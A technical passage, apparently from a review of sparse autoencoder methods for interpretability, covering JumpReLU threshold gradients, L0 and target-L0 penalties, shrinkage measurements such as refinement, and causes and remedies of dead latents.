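An example shows why the width matters. One latent has a threshold of 0.5, with $\lambda = 1$ and a batch of 1,000 inputs, and about 20 pre-activations fall in every stretch of length 0.1. The density is then 0.2, and the true gradient is $(0.25 - 1) \times 0.2 = -0.15$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the window contains about ten inputs just below the threshold and ten just above. $I$ is nearly 0.5 for those below, because the latent is off and its whole value is left unreconstructed, and zero for those above. The estimate averages $-0.1525$, close to the true value.

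With $\varepsilon = 0.8$, the window includes pre-activations as low as 0.1, which are weak evidence of what happens at 0.5, and the estimate averages $-0.17$. This error is a bias, so a larger batch doesn't remove it. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bias almost disappears, but the window contains only two inputs on average. About one batch in seven has no inputs in the window, so its estimate is zero.

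In code, the method needs only two substitute derivatives, known as straight-through estimators. The SAE still uses the true step function and the true JumpReLU when it processes an input. For computing gradients, the derivative with respect to the threshold is set to $-1/\varepsilon$ for the step function and $-\theta/\varepsilon$ for JumpReLU inside the window, and to zero outside it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues show that these two choices, which can look arbitrary, are justified because they reproduce the estimate above exactly.

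They scale the data so that activation vectors have a mean squared length of one, and set both $\varepsilon$ and the starting thresholds to 0.001. The code stores the logarithm of each threshold, which keeps it positive. Replacing the rectangular window with a triangular, Gaussian or other smooth weighting made little difference.

A window of 0.001 is so narrow that hardly any pre-activations in a batch of 4,096 fall inside it, even for the most frequent latents, yet the team says in the discussion under *JumpReLU SAEs Early Access to Gemma 2 SAEs* that the SAEs train well. Its explanation is that the penalty matters mainly for latents that are active often, and that thresholds move so little at each step that the noise averages out. Larger batches and momentum, which should both reduce noise, did not particularly help. The team suspected that a separate window width for each latent would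 help, but this would have required a reliable way to adjust the widths during training.

### Which parameters the penalty trains

Here the sparsity penalty trains only the thresholds. The encoder weights, decoder vectors and offsets receive gradients only from the reconstruction error. This also avoids shrinkage, because the penalty does not push down the values of active latents. Rajamanoharan and colleagues compare the method to TopK, where the weights are also trained only to reconstruct and a separate mechanism enforces sparsity.

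Adding a substitute derivative with respect to the pre-activation would give the other parameters a sparsity gradient too. If a latent were just above its threshold, this gradient would change the encoder weights to push it below. The team tried this and found that it worked less well than applying the sparsity gradient to the thresholds alone.

Anthropic's January 2025 recipe does the opposite and passes gradients through the straight-through estimator to all parameters. Its tanh penalty depends on the size of an activation, so the penalty's gradient can reach the encoder. Suppose a latent is weakly active on an input where its concept is absent. With threshold-only training, the penalty can remove this false activation only by raising the threshold, which also removes correct activations of the same size. Anthropic's penalty can also change the encoder weights so that the latent responds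 less to that input. Penalising activation size normally causes shrinkage, but tanh is almost flat for strong activations, which limits this effect.

These results don't directly contradict each other, because the recipes also differ in their penalties and window widths. Anthropic uses $\varepsilon = 2$ on data scaled to an average length of $\sqrt{n}$. For vectors with 1,000 entries, that is about 6% of the average length, so the window is roughly 60 times as wide as DeepMind's relative to the data. Many more inputs then contribute to each threshold update, which could partly explain why *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* found Anthropic's recipe so much easier to use than DeepMind's.

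*SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on synthetic data, provides some support for this explanation. It follows DeepMind's procedure but sets both the starting threshold and the window width to 1.0. With these settings, the JumpReLU SAEs performed well and had few dead latents. So the L0 penalty itself probably did not cause the original recipe to fail on that author's toy data.

### Results on Gemma 2 9B

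Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU and TopK SAEs with the gated SAEs described earlier, using activations from Gemma 2 9B. They trained SAEs of each type, all with about 131,000 latents, at several levels of sparsity and at three sites in each of layers 9, 20 and 31: the residual stream, the attention sublayer's output and the MLP sublayer's output. They measured quality mainly by how much the language model's cross-entropy increased when reconstructions replaced the original activations. Unlike loss recovered, this measure does not depend on a lenient baseline.

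At a given L0, JumpReLU SAEs consistently reconstructed activations better than gated SAEs, and at least as well as TopK SAEs, often slightly better. They also take less compute to train than either, because they don't need the auxiliary loss of gated SAEs or the partial sorting of TopK SAEs. The team described them as a mild improvement over existing methods. The paper presents results for only one language model, though preliminary experiments on the Pythia models gave very similar results.

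The SAEs with better reconstructions did not have clearly more or less interpretable latents. Five people each judged whether one latent from each of 81 SAEs mostly stood for a single concept, without knowing the SAE's type. The ratings were similar for all three types, but with 135 latents per type, the study could have missed a modest difference. Auto-interpretability scores, computed with Google's Gemini Flash on 1,000 latents from each SAE, averaged slightly higher for JumpReLU than for gated SAEs, but varied far more within each type than between types.

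The L0 penalty may not account for all of the improvement over gated SAEs. A gated SAE whose two encoders share weights computes the same kind of function as a JumpReLU SAE, so the difference in reconstruction must come mostly from the loss function used in training. But besides its L1 penalty, a gated SAE's loss has an auxiliary term, which could also contribute to the difference.

The team also tested this more directly by replacing L0 with L1 in the JumpReLU setup. In the online discussion, they reported that this gave a worse frontier, definitely not significantly better than that of gated SAEs. This is the best evidence here that L0 itself improves reconstruction, since the encoder stays the same, but it is an informal remark without figures. The team guessed that the change would also remove JumpReLU's extra dense latents, but did not check.

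### Aiming at a chosen L0

In an L0 penalty, $\lambda$ sets how much each active latent adds to the loss, and the number of active latents then depends on the data. A researcher who wants an average of 50 active latents may have to train several SAEs to find the right $\lambda$. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) calls this a major drawback compared with TopK, where the researcher sets the number directly as $k$.

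Rajamanoharan and colleagues offer a penalty that aims at a target $T$ instead:

$$\lambda\left(\frac{L_0}{T}-1\right)^2$$

where $L_0$ is the number of latents active on the input. The same straight-through estimator trains it. In effect, the price of a latent adjusts itself. With $T = 50$ and $\lambda = 1$, adding a latent costs about 0.008 when 60 are active, and earns about 0.008 when only 40 are. On the residual stream after layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, SAEs trained this way ended close to their targets, and their trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction was similar to that of the ordinary L0 penalty.

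As written, the formula applies to each input separately, so it penalises variation between inputs as well as a wrong average. If one input activates 20 latents and another 80, the average matches the target of 50, but the mean penalty is $0.36\lambda$. This pushes the SAE towards using the same number of latents for every input, as TopK does, and reduces JumpReLU's freedom to use more latents on complicated inputs. Squaring the deviation of the batch average instead would avoid this.

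Google DeepMind has since made a target penalty its standard. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, a collection of open SAEs for Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, use

$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{T}\,(L_0-T)^2$$

with targets between 10 and 150, and add a second penalty on dense latents. They chose the factor $2/T$ so that the push at $L_0 = 2T$ is about as strong as under the ordinary L0 penalty. The formula as printed gives a push of $4\lambda$ there, four times as strong, and a factor of $1/(2T)$ would give exactly $\lambda$, so the published factor may be a slip.

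They kept the window width of 0.001 but raised $\lambda$ from zero over the first 50,000 steps, compared with 10,000 in the original JumpReLU experiments. SAEs that cover several layers at once start from latents taken from single-layer SAEs, so too many latents are active at first. For these SAEs, they also set the target number of active latents high and lowered it to its final value over 50,000 steps, because an abrupt drop could have made training unstable.

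A researcher can also reach a target number of active latents by keeping the same penalty and adjusting its coefficient during training. *SynthSAEBench* does this automatically for both JumpReLU and L1 SAEs. The adjustment begins immediately for JumpReLU, but for L1 it begins after the first third of training, during which the coefficient rises.

### The Rational Sparse Autoencoder

JumpReLU fixes the shape of the activation function and learns only where it jumps. Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, let training choose the shape as well. They start from an SAE that someone else has already trained and replace its activation function with a ratio of two polynomials, setting negative outputs to zero:

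$$f_i = C_{\text{out}}\left[\frac{P(h_i/C_{\text{in}})}{Q(h_i/C_{\text{in}})}\right]_+$$

All latents share two polynomials, of degrees nine and eight, and two scales, so the change adds only 20 parameters. The new function initially matches the old one, exactly for ReLU and closely for JumpReLU and TopK. All the parameters then train for another 10,000 steps on about 20 million tokens, about 4% of the original training data.

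During this stage the penalty holds L0 at its original value. It squares the relative deviation of the average count from the target, so individual inputs can still use more or fewer latents. To get a gradient, Yin and colleagues replace each latent's contribution to the count, which is zero or one, with a steep S-shaped curve. Unlike DeepMind's estimator, this also sends a sparsity gradient to the encoder.

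The smooth count can differ from the true L0. For SAEs that started as JumpReLU or TopK, many inactive latents were so close to zero that they partly counted as active, and the smooth count came to about 200 when the true L0 was 160. The penalty then made the SAE too sparse. Yin and colleagues fixed this by counting pre-activations above the point where the activation function becomes positive. In one run, the function then also became positive for strongly negative pre-activations, so almost every latent was active even though the smooth count matched the target. They added another penalty to prevent this.

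They also replaced the target with an ordinary L1 penalty. Whatever the coefficient, the results stayed on the original SAE's frontier. A more flexible activation function was therefore not enough to improve the trade-off when the penalty still had L1's slope.

A control experiment tests the opposite combination, with the new penalty and the old activation function. It uses SAEs with 4,096 latents on Pythia-160M, and all the versions in each row have nearly the same L0:

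| Original SAE | L0 | Original error | Fine-tuned, function fixed | Fine-tuned, function learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 122 | 2.60 | 2.54 | 1.69 |
| JumpReLU | 155 | 1.34 | 1.33 | 1.31 |
| TopK | 160 | 1.30 | 1.29 | 1.24 |

Penalising L0 reduced the squared error by only 2% with a fixed ReLU, but by 35% with a learned function, which developed a smooth version of JumpReLU's jump that wasn't built in. Along with the L1 result, this suggests that the penalty and the encoder have to change together. The control is weaker evidence about how well a ReLU SAE would do if trained with an L0 penalty from the start, because 20 million tokens may be too few to undo directions that the SAE learned under L1.

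SAEs that already had a jump gained little, which suggests that JumpReLU's fixed shape is close to good enough. For ReLU SAEs, the largest reported gains came from SAEs with many active latents. Yin and colleagues report error reductions of 75% on Pythia-160M, with about 500 active latents per token, and 69% on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, with about 1,270. The reduction was 25% on Pythia with about 40 active latents per token, and 3% on GPT-2 with about 50. They did not study whether the latents became easier to interpret. In a basic check on one SAE, classifiers that used all the latents were as accurate after the change as before.

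### SoftSAE and its softened budget

*SoftSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) starts from TopK and penalises a predicted number of active latents, $\hat{k}$. A small additional network predicts $\hat{k}$ for each input, up to some maximum. A smooth version of TopK then multiplies the activations by weights between zero and one that add up to $\hat{k}$. Because these weights change smoothly with $\hat{k}$, the reconstruction error can train the network that predicts it.

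Without a penalty, the network would always ask for a large budget. The obvious remedy is to charge for any excess of the average budget over a target $k$, using $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbb{E}[\hat{k}] - k)$. But the slope of this penalty jumps from zero to one exactly at the target, which is where training should settle. Stępień and colleagues expected this to make training unstable and softened the corner:

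$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\!\left(1+e^{\beta(\mathbb{E}[\hat{k}]-k)}\right)$$

The slope now rises gradually and equals one half at the target. A larger $\beta$ makes the corner sharper. The penalty is also slightly positive below the target. This margin was useful because SAEs trained without it tended to activate too many latents after training.

The smooth weights create a loophole similar to the one with decoder norms. A latent with a tiny weight uses almost none of the budget but can still carry information to the decoder. For the last part of training, Stępień and colleagues therefore freeze the network that sets the budget and switch to ordinary TopK, with $\hat{k}$ rounded to a whole number.

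The budgets vary in a sensible way. For SAEs trained on CLIP, a model that represents images, a single bird against a plain background gets a small budget, while images with several objects or with text get large ones. The benefits for reconstruction are harder to see. On the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, with 16,384 latents, SoftSAE did slightly worse than BatchTopK at the lower targets:

| Target | BatchTopK L0 | BatchTopK variance explained | SoftSAE L0 | SoftSAE variance explained |
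|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19.5 | 83.1% | 18.0 | 82.1% |
| 40 | 38.3 | 85.7% | 36.7 | 84.6% |
| 80 | 75.6 | 88.2% | 74.4 | 87.4% |

Part of the gap is due to SoftSAE's lower L0. L0 fell 7% to 10% short of the target here but overshot it by 2% to 7% on CLIP, so the softened budget controls sparsity only approximately. SoftSAE had less feature absorption than BatchTopK at all three targets, for example 0.093 against 0.116 at a target of 80. Training took about 6 hours instead of 2.5. The experiments leave out JumpReLU, which already lets the number of active latents vary between inputs without a second network.

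### Stochastic gates

An older way to train on L0 randomly chooses what to keep. Louizos, Welling and Kingma introduced it for the weights of neural networks in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization* (2017). They multiply each weight by a random gate between zero and one. They generate each gate by drawing a number from a smooth distribution on that range, stretching the range slightly, for example to $-0.1$ to $1.1$, and then clipping the result to between zero and one. Clipping makes some gates exactly zero, about 23% of them with the paper's example settings.

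Each gate has a parameter that shifts this distribution, and the probability that the gate is open changes smoothly with this parameter. The sum of these probabilities is the expected number of open gates, or expected L0, and it has an ordinary gradient. JumpReLU training also differentiates an average instead of a single count, but it averages over the data, so the SAE stays deterministic, while stochastic gates add noise to the network during training.

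*On Sparsifying Encoder Outputs in Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2020) applied these gates to activations in sequence-to-sequence language models, which encode a text as a series of vectors and then generate another text from them. The gates learn which vectors to drop, and the penalty is the expected number that remain. This method selects whole vectors, whereas an SAE selects directions within a vector.

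*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) used a toy task to compare stochastic gates with TopK as ways to make a language model's weights sparse. Under a strong penalty, the gates often switched off every weight, and the model could then learn nothing more. The researchers changed the penalty so that it no longer rewarded going below a fixed number of active weights, and they started training with many of the gates already closed. Even with both changes, the model's loss was slightly higher than with TopK at every level of sparsity.

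## Removing the penalty, and direct tests of shrinkage

Flatter penalties are meant to select latents without distorting their activations. A simpler way to avoid the distortion is to apply no penalty while the SAE learns how large its activations should be. Researchers can train with L1 and then switch it off for a short final stage, or train without a penalty from the start and use TopK to fix the number of active latents.

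### Fine-tuning after L1 training

In *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, Wright and Sharkey (2024) tried a final training stage without the L1 penalty ("feature suppression" is their name for shrinkage). They first used ordinary L1 to train an SAE with 2,048 latents on the residual stream after each of Pythia-70M's six layers, with six passes over 100 million tokens of web text. In five of the six layers, the reconstructions were on average less than 90% as long as the original activations.

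They then gave each latent a scaling factor, which multiplies the latent's activation before decoding, and trained a few of the SAE's parameters on reconstruction error alone. The table shows average changes over the six layers. The perplexity gap is how much worse the language model predicts text when the SAE's reconstructions replace the model's activations.

| Trained parameters | Squared error | Perplexity gap |
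|---|---|---|
| None new (more training with L1) | −0.2% | −0.5% |
| Scaling factors | −6.0% | −15.6% |
| Scaling factors, decoder offset | −6.1% | −16.2% |
| Scaling factors, decoder offset, decoder vectors | −8.8% | −24.1% |

Fine-tuning the encoder did not work, because every version that trained any part of it, even just its offsets, activated far more latents per token. This is expected, since without a penalty, activating an extra latent usually lowers the loss. Freezing the encoder keeps L0 unchanged, but then fine-tuning can't improve the choice of latents. The decoder vectors hardly changed direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.983 to the originals.

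The method mostly corrects activation sizes, which limits what it can achieve. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that correcting sizes alone closes only a small part of the gap to a gated SAE.

The individual corrections also test the one-latent formula, which predicts that every active latent loses the same amount, so weak latents should need the largest scaling factors. As predicted, the scaling factors in layer 5 fell as activation strength rose (a correlation of −0.71 with its logarithm), and the absolute increase in activation was almost unrelated to strength (−0.08). But frequent latents gained more than rare ones, which the formula doesn't predict (a correlation of 0.57 between log frequency and the absolute increase).

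A possible explanation is regression dilution, which Wright and Sharkey describe as a separate reason for low activations. Suppose a latent outputs 1 on 100 inputs. On 50 of them its concept is present with a true size of 1, and the other 50 are false activations that come from overlap with other concepts. A single scaling factor $s$ has to serve all 100 inputs, so the total squared error is

$$50(1-s)^2 + 50s^2$$

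which is lowest at $s = 0.5$. The correct activations end up at half their true size without any penalty. If rare latents have a larger share of false activations, fine-tuning will raise them less. Only a better encoder could fix this.

The extra stage takes fairly little training. Most versions converged within 20 to 30 million tokens, about 3% to 5% of the original training, though Wright and Sharkey suggest training for longer if very rare latents matter. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, also found a short final stage sufficient for a different purpose. For the last 25 million tokens, the SAE kept any sparsity penalty it had but was also trained to preserve the language model's predictions. This cut the increase in cross-entropy by 20% to 50%. TopK SAEs improved as well as ReLU ones, so a gain from fine-tuning does not by itself show shrinkage.

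### Fixing the number of active latents

TopK needs no sparsity penalty at any stage. Makhzani and Frey introduced the method in *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013), and Gao and colleagues later scaled it up for language models. Its encoder and loss are:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2$$

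In the running example, a selected latent with a true value of 2 has no reason to output anything but 2.

TopK has no penalty in its loss, but *AbsTopK* shows that the TopK activation function corresponds to an implicit L0 regulariser. An L0 penalty adds a fixed amount to the loss for each active latent, and TopK limits how many latents can be active, but neither penalises larger activations more. The slope argument predicts no shrinkage under any such flat penalty, so the lack of shrinkage under TopK doesn't show that penalties are a mistake.

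The drawback of a quota is that someone has to choose it in advance, and it is the same for every input. With $k = 5$, an input containing three concepts still gets five latents, and an input containing eight loses some of them. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this is probably suboptimal and would prefer to constrain the average, as BatchTopK does. BatchTopK still requires choosing $k$, and that choice can be wrong. In *Sparse but Wrong*, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs whose L0 was too low did poorly when a classifier could use only a few latents to detect a known concept.

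TopK SAEs also adapt to the $k$ they train with. When Gao and colleagues allowed more active latents after training, the error fell for values slightly above $k$ and then rose substantially. Adding a second reconstruction loss with $4k$ active latents, at one eighth of the weight, fixed this but made the SAE slightly worse at $k$ itself.

### The refinement test

Better reconstruction alone can't tell us whether TopK avoids shrinkage, because an SAE with better directions would also reconstruct better. Gao and colleagues therefore tested the activations directly, with a method that statisticians already used to correct the Lasso:

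1. Run the encoder on an input and record which latents are active.
2. Freeze that set of latents and the decoder.
3. Adjust only the activations of those latents to minimise the squared error, without letting any become negative.
4. Compare the new activations with the old ones.

If the SAE systematically underestimates its activations, the new ones will be larger on average.

For example, take three latents with decoder vectors at right angles and true values of 2, 0.8 and 0.3. With $\lambda = 1$, L1 subtracts 0.5 from the first two and switches the third off. Suppose that a TopK SAE with $k = 2$ selects the same two latents, but that its encoder is slightly inaccurate and outputs 2.1 and 0.7:

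| | First latent | Second latent | Average | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.59 |
| L1, refined | 2 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.09 |
| TopK | 2.1 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.11 |
| TopK, refined | 2 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.09 |

Refinement raises the average L1 activation by 56% and leaves the TopK average unchanged. It lowers the error in both cases, so a lower error is not evidence of shrinkage. The remaining error of 0.09 comes from the third latent, which refinement can't switch on.

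Gao and colleagues used activations from GPT-2 small and from models in the GPT-4 family, on passages of 64 tokens. They note that each result either looked similar on both or covers only one of them. Refinement tended to raise the activations of their ReLU SAEs, which used an L1 penalty, but not those of their TopK SAEs. The TopK activations also changed less in size. Refinement noticeably improved reconstruction for both kinds of SAE, but closed only part of the gap between them. The rest of TopK's advantage must come from its decoder or its choice of latents, which fits the result for gated SAEs. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, cites this experiment for the claim that TopK avoids shrinkage.

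Bal repeated the test in July 2026 on a synthetic model that compresses 32 concepts into eight dimensions. Each concept is absent from 95% of inputs, and the model learned to represent 22 of them and dropped the rest. Bal trained SAEs with 128 latents on its activations and refined them on 5,000 activations from outside the training data:

| | L1 | TopK |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 4.23 | 4.00 |
| Change in average activation | +22.5% | −0.05% |
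| Reduction in squared error | 91.2% | 64.8% |

The difference in the second row is clear evidence of shrinkage under L1. The 91% is harder to interpret because it is a reduction in the L1 SAE's own error, not in the gap between L1 and TopK. Refinement also removed 65% of the TopK SAE's error without changing its average activation, so much of the 91% reduction probably has nothing to do with shrinkage. In eight dimensions, four freely adjustable activations can fit a large part of almost any input. A few dozen would have much less freedom to do this in GPT-2 small, whose activation vectors have 768 entries.

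The toy model results also seem to conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that refinement closes only part of the gap between L1 and TopK. Before refinement, the average errors were 0.0143 for L1 and 0.0106 for TopK. If the percentages in the table apply to these averages, refinement leaves about 0.0013 for L1 and 0.0037 for TopK, so L1 ends up with the lower error. But the L1 SAE had learned worse directions, recovering 77% of the 22 represented concepts, while the TopK SAE recovered all of them.

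TopK removes the L1 penalty, but it also replaces the ReLU, which *Jumping Ahead* identifies as a second cause of shrinkage. Refinement would reverse shrinkage from both causes, so comparing an L1 SAE with a TopK SAE can't separate their effects. Refining TopK SAEs trained with and without an added L1 term would isolate the penalty's effect. Delisle and Tan trained such SAEs, but to study consistency between training runs.

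### What each measurement can detect

The ratio of lengths that Wright and Sharkey used is the easiest measurement to make but the hardest to interpret. An unbiased reconstruction whose squared error is 20% of the input's squared length is about 89% as long as the input, because $\sqrt{0.8} \approx 0.89$, so a ratio below 0.9 can occur without any shrinkage. Their better evidence of shrinkage is that fine-tuning raised the ratio, for example from 0.84 to 0.93 in layer 3. The remaining 7% need not be shrinkage, because once the scaling factors and the decoder offset minimise the squared error, no overall rescaling can reduce it further, and $\gamma$ therefore equals one.

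$\gamma$ accounts for the reconstruction error, but it is one number for the whole SAE. Refinement corrects each active latent separately on every input, so it can show which latents have activations that are too small. However, corrections in opposite directions can cancel when averaged. In the regression dilution example, the latent outputs 0.5 on all 100 inputs. Refinement raises 50 of these activations to 1 and lowers the other 50 to 0, so the average stays at 0.5. $\gamma$ is also exactly one. Neither the average nor $\gamma$ shows that the 50 correct activations are half their true size, but the spread of the individual changes would.

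Refinement can also overstate shrinkage, because it finds the best activations for the selected latents, which are not always the true ones. For example, two latents might have decoder vectors of length one with an inner product of 0.5, and true activations of 1 and 0.3. With $\lambda = 1$, L1 sets the first latent to 0.65 and switches the second off. Refinement then raises the first to 1.15, because it now also reconstructs part of the second's contribution. This rise of 0.50 overstates the true shrinkage of 0.35.

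### How direct the evidence is for each penalty

Gao and colleagues and Bal applied refinement only to L1 and TopK. For most of the other methods, the best available evidence is $\gamma$ or something weaker:

| Method | Most direct evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Refinement and $\gamma$ | Activations rise; $\gamma$ below one |
| TopK | Refinement | No average change |
| Gated SAE | $\gamma$ | About one |
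| L0 with JumpReLU | $\gamma$ | Close to one |
| P-annealing | $\gamma$ | Better than L1 |
| Square root | Length of reconstructions | Closer to the original than under L1 |
| Tanh | Slope; loss recovered | Less shrinkage expected |
| Farrell's penalty | Slope; squared error | Less shrinkage expected |
| L1 weighted by decoder norm | Equivalence to L1 | Same shrinkage expected |

In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained JumpReLU SAEs with a penalty on deviations from a target L0. They used about 50 million tokens of medical text and layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. $\gamma$ was close to one for all of these SAEs and for the Gemma Scope SAEs used for comparison. This is much better evidence about shrinkage than JumpReLU's lead over gated SAEs in reconstruction. For gated SAEs, Rajamanoharan and colleagues confirmed their one-layer result on Pythia-2.8B.

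The evidence that tanh reduces shrinkage is less direct. Anthropic tested the tanh penalty in February 2024 as a remedy for shrinkage but did not report a measurement of it. The gains in L0 and loss recovered could have come from the SAEs learning different directions, and the increase in dense latents suggests that they did learn different ones. Tanh very likely reduces shrinkage to some extent, because it is so flat for strong activations, but the size of the effect in a trained SAE is unknown. Benchmark rankings are also indirect evidence. The standard ReLU SAE came last on loss recovered in the *SAEBench* comparison by Karvonen and colleagues, but shrinkage is only one of several possible reasons.

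Refining more kinds of SAE would not be difficult. In *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) already did the necessary calculation for Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs and a similar collection for Llama 3.1, refitting the activations by least squares while keeping the active latents and the decoder fixed. They did this to compare interventions, such as using 12 latents to switch Llama's preferred verb between *is* and *are*. The original activations succeeded in 175 of 304 cases. After scaling to the same overall strength, the refitted ones failed in 11 of those 175, so refitting had changed the relative sizes of the activations and not just their overall scale. Zhang and colleagues report these effects on the model's answers but don't report the average change in activation, which would show directly whether an L0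 penalty leaves any shrinkage.

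## Dead latents and unstable training

Refitting activations can correct a latent that activates too weakly, but not a dead latent, which has no activation to correct. Further training often can't help either, because an inactive latent in an ordinary ReLU SAE gets no gradient. The latent can become active again only if a parameter it shares with live latents changes, such as the decoder offset that many encoders subtract from their input.

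### Does the penalty kill latents?

Templeton, Batson and Henighan at Anthropic made the main case for blaming the L1 penalty in February 2024. In their widest SAEs, most latents activated extremely rarely and had no obvious meaning. Neel Nanda, who had replicated the work, found that the encoder vectors of these latents all pointed in nearly the same direction, even in SAEs trained from different random starts, while their decoder vectors looked random.

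The Anthropic researchers traced the shared direction to a few of the language model's neurons that are weakly active on all text. Ordinary latents put similar weight on these neurons, but they also put large weights on others, and the rare latents did not. The researchers hypothesized that the rare latents never developed a useful decoder vector, so training pushed their activations down whenever they activated, which shrank their weights on most neurons. The weakly active neurons were an exception because they gave the encoder a nearly constant input. A weight with the opposite sign to a constant input acts as a negative offset, so training would have increased these weights to keep the latent inactive. They concluded that the L1 penalty kills latents before they develop a useful direction.

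Suppose a latent's decoder vector is at right angles to everything the SAE still has to reconstruct. An activation of $f$ then adds $f^2$ to the squared error and $\lambda\varphi(f)$ to the penalty. At $f = 0.1$ with $\lambda = 1$, the squared error has a slope of 0.2, while the penalty has a slope of 1 for L1, 0.99 for tanh (with $A = B = 1$) and 1.58 for the square root. Most of the downward push on the activation therefore comes from the penalty, and lowering the power from 1 (L1) to 1/2 (the square root) makes that push stronger. Removing the penalty would not fully protect a useless latent, because the squared error also pushes its activation down.

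The February note bases all this on the encoder weights and describes no experiment that varied the penalty. Simon and colleagues later ran one on Stable Diffusion 3.5, an image-generation model. They first subtracted a typical activation vector from the data, so that no latents were dead at the start, and then trained ReLU SAEs with four strengths of L1. At the highest strength, about 80% of the latents died during training, so a strong L1 penalty can kill latents that started out alive. However, the experiment varied only the penalty's strength, not its shape, and they report that gradually lowering $k$ in a TopK SAE can also kill latents. The cause may therefore be pressure towards sparsity in any form.

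### Latents that start out dead

Many latents die without any such pressure. Simon and colleagues' explanation begins by splitting a latent's pre-activation into two parts. With encoder weights $\mathbf{w}$ and an average activation vector $\boldsymbol{\mu}$,

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol{\mu} + \mathbf{w}\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})$$

The first part is the same for every input. Suppose one entry of $\mathbf{x}$ is always about 1,000 and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A latent that starts with a weight of 0.01 on the large entry gets a constant contribution of about 10 and is active on every input, while one that starts with a weight of $-0.01$ gets about $-10$ and never activates.

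The share of latents that start out dead depends on a ratio $r$, the length of the average vector divided by the typical size of the variation around it. For random starting weights and a test on 100,000 inputs, Simon and colleagues derive

$$\text{share dead} \approx \Phi\!\left(t - \frac{4.26}{r}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For latents whose pre-activation never rises above zero, $t = 0$. For latents that never make the top 64 out of 8,192, $t = 2.42$. The formula gives:

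| Ratio $r$ | Never above zero | Never in the top 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| Very large | 50% | 99.2% |

The protein model AlphaFold3 has a ratio of about 15, and 98% of its latents started out dead. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, the ratio had a rank correlation with the initial death rate of 0.82 for the first kind of death and 0.89 for the second.

Training revives the two kinds of dead latents at different speeds. Latents that are dead only because they rank outside the top 64 return fairly quickly, once the activations of the top-ranked latents shrink. Latents with permanently negative pre-activations return only after the decoder offset has learned the average vector. On AlphaFold3, the offset had covered less than 0.3% of the distance to that average after 100,000 steps.

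Starting the offset at the centre of the data avoids the wait, and it also gave better latents on the protein model ESM3. A centred SAE with 2,048 latents captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an uncentred one with 8,192 captured 73. The mean can be a poor centre, however. On one layer of the language model ModernBERT, a few extreme tokens distorted the mean so much that subtracting it raised the initial death rate from 55% to 89%. Subtracting the geometric median, which extreme tokens hardly affect, reduced the rate to zero. Centring also fails when nearly all the variation lies in a few directions. In the genomic model Evo1, 4 of 4,096 directions hold 99% of the variance, and about 58% of the latents were still dead after training.

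This explanation matters less for the models used in most comparisons of penalties. GPT-2 and Pythia have low ratios, and centring changed little for them. Simon and colleagues were able to train TopK SAEs with no dead latents on every language model they tried.

### SAEs without a penalty

TopK SAEs and their variants have no sparsity penalty, but they often need extra measures to prevent dead latents. The usual remedy is an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error the live ones leave. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% dead latents without countermeasures. When they combined this loss with an encoder initialized as the transpose of the decoder, 7% of the latents in their 16-million-latent SAE were dead. They note that only 12 million of the 34 million latents in one of Anthropic's L1 SAEs were alive, but the two SAEs differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate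 the effect of the penalty.

Smaller experiments also show the need for the auxiliary loss. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports 286 dead latents in a penalty-free SAE without the loss and none with it, at about the same reconstruction quality. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025), TopK SAEs with a lower $k$ took much longer to lose their dead latents even with the auxiliary loss, and some of the sparsest never lost them all.

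On the synthetic data of *SynthSAEBench*, L1 SAEs had no problem with dead latents as long as $\lambda$ rose gradually, but the number of dead latents in BatchTopK SAEs increased at an L0 of 15, despite an auxiliary loss. Some of these latents activated occasionally, but too rarely to count as alive over a million samples.

The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes crowding out, a cause of dead latents that applies with or without a penalty. Once some latents have captured the common patterns, the rest have little useful left to add. Another cause is the Adam optimiser, whose running averages go stale while a latent is inactive. When the latent briefly activates, the next update can be large enough to make it inactive again.

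### Aligning the encoder and decoder

In *Aligned Training* (May 2026), Brzozowski and Chung blame a mismatch between a latent's encoder weights $\mathbf{w}$, which determine when it activates, and its decoder vector $\mathbf{d}$. They measure the match by the inner product $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{d}$. In trained SAEs for three language models, its values clustered near one and near zero. Higher values correlated only moderately (0.32) with better auto-interpretability scores.

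Their remedy is to force the inner product to equal one for every latent. The training code stores a free vector $\mathbf{z}$ and computes the encoder weights from it:

$$\mathbf{w} = \mathbf{z} + \frac{1-\mathbf{z}\cdot\mathbf{d}}{\|\mathbf{d}\|^2}\,\mathbf{d}$$

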